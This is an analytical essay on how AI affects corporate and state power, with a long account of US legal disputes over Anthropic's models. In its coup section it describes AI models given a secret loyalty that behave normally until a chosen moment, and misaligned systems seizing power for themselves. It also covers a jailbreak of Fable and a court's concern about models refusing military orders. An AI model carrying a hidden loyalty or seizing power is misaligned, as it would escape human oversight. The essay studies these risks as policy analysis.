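*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) argues that people who fear a takeover by intelligent robots overlook the artificial agents they already live with, such as corporations. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation does both, and it also makes plans, keeps records and can outlive its founders. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman similarly describes states and corporations as artificial persons that humans built to do what individuals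 could not. List goes further and treats group agents as a special case of AI, with people as the hardware instead of electronics.

List accepts that a corporation consists of people and an AI system does not. A company's beliefs and actions depend on what its members think and do, whereas the designers of an AI system may have no part in its later behaviour. A company does nothing if all its staff stay at home, but a trading program can carry on without its programmers.

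The people inside a corporation therefore have some control over it. Kuipers thinks that checks among a company's "organs" usually stop even a founder from changing its priorities. He gives the example of Apple, which forced out Steve Jobs in 1985. He also points out that most of a company's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, who can take it with them when they leave.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) builds on the economist Masahiko Aoki's description of the firm as a set of modules that turn market information into coordinated action. A module can be a department, an algorithm or a mixture of the two. If a fertiliser company replaces its purchasing department with software that makes the same decisions, the firm works as it did before, except that it no longer has purchasing staff who could object to an order.

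### Staff who can refuse

Suppose a storage tank at the fertiliser company has leaked and the directors want to hide it. They need the help of 50 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If these people decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI systems that always obey do the work of 47 of them, the directors need only the other three to cooperate, and the chance of that is 0.95³, or about 86%.

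Real employees are less independent than this, because they share loyalties and fears. Volkswagen's staff kept its cheating on diesel emissions tests secret for years, until outside researchers measured the cars on the road. Employees are therefore a weaker check than the example suggests, but directors who plan something illegal still have to worry about them.

An AI model can also refuse an illegal order, but copies of one model are likely to react in the same way. If 50 copies do the work, with a 5% chance that all refuse and a 95% chance that all comply, the directors succeed 95% of the time, even though each copy is as likely as a person to refuse. A model that reliably refused would stop them more surely than any human workforce. Whether the copies refuse depends heavily on the model's training, and frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose systems, train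 their own models.

Employees can also threaten to leave, though this sometimes protects a company's leader instead of restraining him. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. A board that could have run the company with AI would have had much less reason to give in. Replacing staff with AI strengthens whoever formally controls the company, which may be a board, a founder or a majority shareholder.

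AI companies are already replacing much of their own staff's work with AI. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for a share offering. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company also compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects, and that Claude matched their judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

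Google DeepMind has given a more cautious account. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that the lab's AI progress had not sped up significantly. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

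For the employees' check, the 88% matters more than the share of code AI writes. An engineer who writes no code but reads every change can still notice a hidden instruction and report it. The check disappears only when nobody reads the changes, or when so few people read them that a leader can personally choose every reader.

### Many workers and few managers

A company would gain little from AI workers, even ones that never refused anything, if it needed a human manager for every few of them. Anthropic expects companies to need far fewer managers. It thinks it likely that people will still set the direction, but that a firm of 100 people will be able to do the work of 10,000 or more.

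Such a firm would have many more options than other firms of its size. It could start projects without first hiring and training thousands of specialists, and it could move its whole workforce from one project to another in a day. Its leaders would also have fewer people to persuade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a special class of share will keep Anthropic's founders largely in control after the share offering. They can overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to protect its public mission, only if the employees side with them.

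AI can increase what a corporation is able to do without giving its directors more control. Anthropic also describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. It is least certain about whether anyone could keep such systems aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's warning that rare faults could grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". In that case, the outcomes would be attributed to the company even though its directors had not chosen them.

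### Knowledge that states want

AI can also give a company knowledge that governments consider vital to their security. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them. Both companies had told the American government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

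Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The December findings gave the two companies considerable influence over other people. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, called for faster encryption upgrades because of what AI companies had told it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in price that week while cybersecurity shares soared. Such knowledge also leaves a company less free to direct itself, because officials have a strong reason to want a say in what it publishes. Jay Clayton, the director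 of national intelligence, called cooperation between these companies and the government "essential" to national security. The public statements about consultation don't establish whether the companies took advice or officials had the final word.

Companies and intelligence agencies have made such arrangements before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, and outside researchers published the method only around 1990. An AI company probably can't keep a similar advantage for that long, because two such companies separately found weaknesses within months, and other laboratories also have capable models.

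### Gradual disempowerment

If AI did most of the work in every large organisation, the loss of employees as a check on power would affect far more than companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's participation. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also steer them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

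AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work. Households that earn less spend less, which gives firms less reason to make what those households want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens, like some governments that live on oil revenue. Companies that profit from these changes can use their wealth to influence policy in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling.

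Companies can lose self-direction by adopting AI even if nobody wants that outcome. Suppose AI can save each of the twenty competing fertiliser companies $5 a tonne by making purchasing decisions, but only if no human has to approve each one. Once most of the companies have adopted the system and cut their prices, a company whose directors insist on approving every purchase loses its customers. AI has given all twenty companies new options, but they have less self-direction than before because competition determines how much their directors must delegate.

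People can delegate to AI without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deference to AI as disempowering only if it distorts people's picture of reality, or leads them to make value judgements or take actions that are not really their own. A board that accepts AI forecasts because they have been accurate still runs the company. If the directors can no longer explain why the company makes fertiliser, and approve whatever the system proposes, they probably no longer run it.

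Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and none produces resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps long before it can do most jobs, because they respond to what they think is coming. Voters went against the data-centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballots in November 2026, which supports this view.

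Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but think it will be hard to coordinate because companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on its timing. Voters can block a data centre while the company still needs their land and their government still needs their votes, but they would have less leverage after a long period of automation. Jedlička's objection makes disempowerment look less inevitable, but it doesn't show that people will resist in time.

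The comparison with oil states is weaker evidence than it seems. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of AI income on democracy depends on who receives it and whether citizens already control the recipient when the money arrives.

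### Could a few people seize power?

A coup would be a faster way to cause the same loss of control. Coup leaders have always needed the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed in three days.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. The models would behave normally until the right moment, when armies and ministries might already be using them. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

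The second danger is unusual because the head of an arms manufacturer cannot normally command weapons after the army has bought them, but the developer of an AI model with a secret loyalty might still be able to command the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outside assessors check for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

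The argument faces two practical difficulties. An AI company has no army, and military forces still consist mostly of people. Exclusive access also requires a large lead, but Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses at about the same time. The first difficulty could shrink if armies automate, and the second if one company's models start improving themselves much faster than its competitors' do. Either way, a head of government with a company's help would need far less force than the company alone, because the army already takes the government's orders.

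A commenter on the paper's page on LessWrong, an online forum, argues that the plotters would also have to trust the AI systems they used to seize power. They could not easily have people supervise those systems, so badly aligned ones might take power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

The remedy also depends on who is likely to plot a coup. Giving officials access to a company's strongest models makes it harder for the company's leaders to act alone, but it also makes a coup by the president easier if those officials all answer to the president.

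### Companies run by AI

In all these cases people still run the company, at least formally. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that American law might already allow a company with no people in it. Someone would set up a limited liability company, whose members can arrange most matters by agreement. The agreement would require the company to do whatever a computer program decided. The founder would then transfer money to the company and resign as its only member, leaving a legal person that could own property and sign contracts on the program's instructions.

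Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that under some of these laws the founder's agreement could override that rule. Other scholars doubt that a court would accept this, since legislators almost certainly never intended it. Even if Bayern is right, legislators could close the gap by adding a sentence to the law, although a state that earns fees from registering companies might be slow to do so.

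*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI runs but people must own. It is meant to help victims identify whom to sue, which can be hard because an AI system can copy itself, merge with others and vanish. An AI manager would need a secure digital certificate to commit the A-corp to anything, and every certificate would be traceable to a registered human owner. A-corps would need new law, because Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

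The A-corp would also give its AI managers a reason to obey the law. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and the A-corp would own both. If it had to pay damages, its managers would have less to spend on their goals. They would therefore share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as coherent agents and respond to fines as ordinary companies do.

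This works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose it can save $300,000 by dumping waste, with a 20% chance that a court orders it to pay $5 million. It can't lose more than it owns, so if it owns $2 million, its expected loss is $400,000, which is more than it would save. If it owns only $1 million, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and dumping becomes profitable. Owners could exploit this by giving each A-corp very little money, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. A fine would also have little effect on a system that had a single goal to achieve by tomorrow and no use for money after that.

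### Who should answer for an autonomous system?

List examines the same problem in terms of responsibility. When an autonomous system causes harm, its designers, owners and operators may all have been careful, so that nobody bears responsibility in proportion to the harm. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or someone else takes on full responsibility for it. To be fit, the system must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the information it needs to judge its choices, and control what it does. Where no system can meet this standard, List suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

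*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, argues that both conditions are mistaken. A medical system might diagnose patients more accurately than doctors without being capable of moral judgement, and banning it for that reason would lead to more deaths. Strict liability would hold people fully liable for harm that, by assumption, they are not fully responsible for. A company's directors agreed to answer for the company, but nobody has that role for an AI system. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, which compensates patients without blaming anyone.

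The reply is convincing about the first condition, but less so about strict liability for companies. A company that earns money from a diagnostic system can include the cost of occasional harm in its price, and making it pay need not imply that it did wrong. No-fault insurance compensates victims equally well, but it gives the company less reason to make its system safer unless premiums rise with the harm each system causes. List's rule would also stop a company from avoiding liability by handing its riskiest decisions to a machine.

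### Chips, electricity and capital

An AI workforce cannot resign, but it needs chips and electricity. A company that replaces people with AI therefore depends less on its staff and more on its suppliers, which governments can often control more easily than they can thousands of employees.

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that need them. A government with authority over either company can decide which AI companies get more computing power. Data centres also need building permits and grid connections, and they are too large to hide.

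Many AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers that may also compete with them. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and Google develops rival models. Cleveland's independent refiners were in a similar position because they depended on railroads that favoured Standard Oil. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose money if it denied Anthropic computing power.

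These supplies are expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand, so it has to earn, borrow or raise most of the money. Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors that their businesses are growing while assuring governments that their models are safe. A regulator's doubts can be very expensive at such a time, as when China stopped Ant Group's offering two days before trading was due to start.

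*Sovereignty at Bay* (Vernon, 1971) helps explain how this dependence changes over time. A foreign mining company can demand good terms before it builds a mine, because it could still go elsewhere. Once the mine exists, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or change the rules. An AI company with a data centre faces the same risk, but the chips become outdated within several years, so the government has to keep the company willing to invest. The company can also copy its models to another country much faster than a mining company can open a new mine, if it finds enough computing power there and export law allows it.

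Dependence on physical supplies therefore makes an AI company less secure without necessarily reducing what it can do while those supplies last. It also gives officials crude control over the company. They can slow or stop it by cutting off its chips or electricity, but they would not learn from this whether a model has a secret loyalty or what the company has discovered. And the more hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the company's models, the more harm officials would do to the public by shutting the models down.

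## How much control does the United States government have over AI companies?

Congress has passed hardly any laws specifically for AI companies. But in 2026 the federal government barred one of them, Anthropic, from the military's supply chains, and later made it withdraw its two most capable models for nearly three weeks. Officials relied on procurement and export laws that Congress wrote mainly to guard against spies, saboteurs and foreign armies.

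### Two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records as undisputed that Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

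Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. After it handed over the finished model, it could not see what the military typed, change how the model behaved or switch it off.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

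On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

### The measures of February and March

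Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Over the next five days the government took four measures, which later met different fates in court:

| Date | Measure | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | A California court barred agencies from carrying this out |
| 27 February | Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | The California court struck this down |
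| 3 March | Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a military procurement law, section 3252 | The California court struck this down |
| 3 March | Hegseth applied a similar label under a government-wide procurement law, section 4713 | An appeals court in Washington upheld this |

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so following the order literally would have required them to stop renting computing power to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised the order. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

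The government could punish Anthropic, but parts of it still wanted the company's products. The Pentagon didn't behave as if it had found a saboteur. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment on 2 March, was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft, saying the two sides were "very close". In April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

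### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August, deciding nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour.

She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had argued that it would have taken the same measures because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing in public. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and officials first suggested they were a security risk after the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.

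Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labelling it. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires this unless there is real urgency. She noted that the appeals court in Washington had recently required such notice even for Hesai, which the Pentagon had designated a Chinese military company.

Finally, Lin found that Hegseth had violated section 3252. Congress had told the defence secretary to consider less intrusive measures first, and nothing in the government's records showed that he had done so. The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that this was impossible, the government argued that the company might hide something harmful in a later version. Lin replied that many other software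 suppliers could do the same.

None of this forced the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means.

### The appeals ruling

The challenge to the second label followed a different procedure. A company has to contest a section 4713 designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

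On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

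This danger does not require anyone at Anthropic to access a military computer, so the evidence that defeated Michael's first claim does not rule it out. But the record in California gives some reason to doubt that the danger was large. In one incident the government relied on, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the national security version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

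### Why the two courts could disagree

The two procurement laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Under section 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. Section 4713 has a similar list, but it covers acts by "any person" and ends with "otherwise manipulate".

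*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes how much the decision depended on the verb "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no implication of bad intent. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

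Suppose section 4713 covered chemicals, and the fertiliser company sold ammonium nitrate to an army on condition that nobody made explosives from it. The company states this condition openly and does not tamper with the product. Under the majority's reading, it could still be a supply-chain risk because it limits what the army can do with the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would disagree, because she read the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

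Henderson's reading seems better. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the list, so a reader would expect it to mean something equally underhand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading also puts many suppliers at risk, since software licences routinely restrict how customers may use them.

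The best argument on the other side is that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a danger even without meaning any harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. If a soldier's software refuses an order, the soldier is no safer because the refusal was well intended. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which nobody disputed it could do, but a weaker reason for the label, which also covers Claude inside other contractors' products. The Pentagon argued that ordinary purchasing rules could not handle the problem, but Lin noted that those rules already restrict some subcontractors and that nobody had explained why they were inadequate.

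The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the definitions cannot explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view of the motive, since he told Anthropic to accept a term and did not ask it to keep quiet. The breadth of the measures supports Lin's view, because a Pentagon worried only about how Claude would perform in military systems had no need to stop contractors from using it for payroll. The contract dispute may explain the exclusion from military systems, and anger at public criticism may explain much of the rest.

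The August ruling did not remove the second label. In September the government told the appeals court that the two labels were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

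### The order of 12 June

While both cases were pending, the Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic. In early June the company had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

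Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing its users' nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by blocking all users, so within hours it took both models offline worldwide.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew using export law would block the models for Americans too, and wanted that result. On this view, export law was convenient because no other law gave the government clear authority to block the models for Americans. Axios had quoted one official as saying that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

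### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also require a company to get a licence for a transaction by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Before the Anthropic order, officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method was familiar but the order's breadth had no precedent.

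The case for the order is strongest if the order concerns a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But an ordinary user never receives the weights. For example, a nurse in Toronto who asks Fable a question sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is a problem for the government. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, but under the department's 2016 rules, potential access alone is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

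The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But in a similar case, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

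Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the models' answers are the export. The rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items such as software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build such software might qualify. However, the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. This theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

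The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. That rule does not obviously apply to civilians in countries such as Canada.

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did so on 23 June. A week later the Commerce Department withdrew the order, which probably gave judges much less reason to settle the question.

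### How dangerous was Fable?

Both sides agreed that a tester had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about what it allowed people to do.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after it refused.

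Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said that the tester had found a few minor software flaws, that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Giving the same tasks to Fable and GPT-5.5 would have tested much of this. If Fable had been no more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.5, the government would have had little reason to withdraw only Anthropic's models. On 26 June the government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. At the start of the dispute, an official had told Axios that Fable should stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. The timing fits this account, but it would also fit if the government had exaggerated the danger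 from the beginning, so the way the dispute ended does not show who was right.

It is also uncertain whether officials were singling Anthropic out. They reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But within two weeks the administration also intervened in the release of an OpenAI model, although OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon.

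### Voluntary review

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials would have up to 30 days to look for dangers, mainly in cybersecurity. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI limited the first release. HSF Kramer doubts that such a review is really voluntary once companies have seen what export controls can do. China's cooking oil producers were in a similar position in 2010, when officials with no legal authority over their prices asked them to freeze them. OpenAI may also have thought the request was sensible, and outsiders can't tell whether a company complied because it agreed or because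 it was afraid.

A company cannot know what the reviewers are looking for. In late June the government had not published the procedures or defined which models the framework covers. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still refusing to release information in early November.

*Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, concludes that the administration has created the licensing regime it said it would not create. That conclusion is right about the effect on the largest companies, but a licensing law would normally give applicants a test to pass and a decision they could appeal.

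### Rules that companies can read

State legislatures have written most of the American law that specifically concerns frontier AI companies. California, New York and Illinois now have similar statutes:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
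| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework explains how a company will test for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides most of what the framework contains. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

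These laws restrict companies' options very little. Companies have to document and report a good deal, but they can still release more or less what they like. If Fable really had been able to build cyber weapons for anyone who asked, California could have required its developer to report the problem, but SB 53 would not have let officials take the model off the market.

### A known rule and an unannounced order

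Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from its best model. A published law that makes every new model wait 30 days for a safety review would delay $300 million of sales. Without the law, there is a 10% chance each year that officials will order the company to withdraw the model for 19 days. That order would cost the company $190 million, so its average loss would be $19 million a year. On these invented figures, the company seems much better off without the law.

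Its customers may disagree, because a hospital can plan around a launch that comes a month late but not around software that disappears without warning. If customers who provide a tenth of the company's sales move to a supplier whose software the US government cannot shut off, the company loses $365 million a year, even in years when the government issues no order. Foreign customers have the most reason to move, because the June order was aimed at them.

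The published law limits the company's range of options more than the unannounced order does, but the order reduces its security more. A company can also prepare for a published law, for instance by testing a model early against the required standard. Anthropic could not have done this, because the government had published no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks.

A good argument for giving the government an emergency power is that nobody can write a rule in advance for every danger. Someone may discover a serious jailbreak after a model's release, and the government might then have only hours to act. But the need for an emergency power does not justify keeping officials' reasons secret or letting them choose the company without a published test. Amodei himself had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment,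 with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

American companies can challenge the government in court. Anthropic won an injunction that stopped federal agencies from carrying out the orders of the president and the defence secretary, whereas Alibaba accepted its fine and thanked the government. But the injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, slightly less time than the June order lasted, and the final ruling took more than five months. A government that withdraws its orders within a few weeks can therefore do a company considerable harm before any judge decides whether the orders were legal.

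## How do China and the European Union limit AI companies?

China and the European Union both have far more law specific to AI companies than the US federal government does. China requires a company to satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public, while the EU generally lets a company release a model first and holds it accountable afterwards.

### Permission to launch

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services open to the public in mainland China. Any service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials interpret that category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. By the end of March 2025, they had registered 346 services.

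In China, the provider is responsible for what its model generates. The output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not call for the overthrow of the state or damage its image. If the model produces something illegal, the company has to remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Singh and Reuel suggest that a repressive government might care what AI models generate partly because generative AI could give people uncensored information and help them get around propaganda.

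A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for some of these duties. The company collects at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a random sample of each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions have to concern China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by building a model that never discusses politics.

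Officials also test the models by asking them questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt without learning clearly why, and that the process took months. The published standard therefore leaves the regulator a good deal of discretion, in addition to whatever influence the state has through party branches and small shareholdings.

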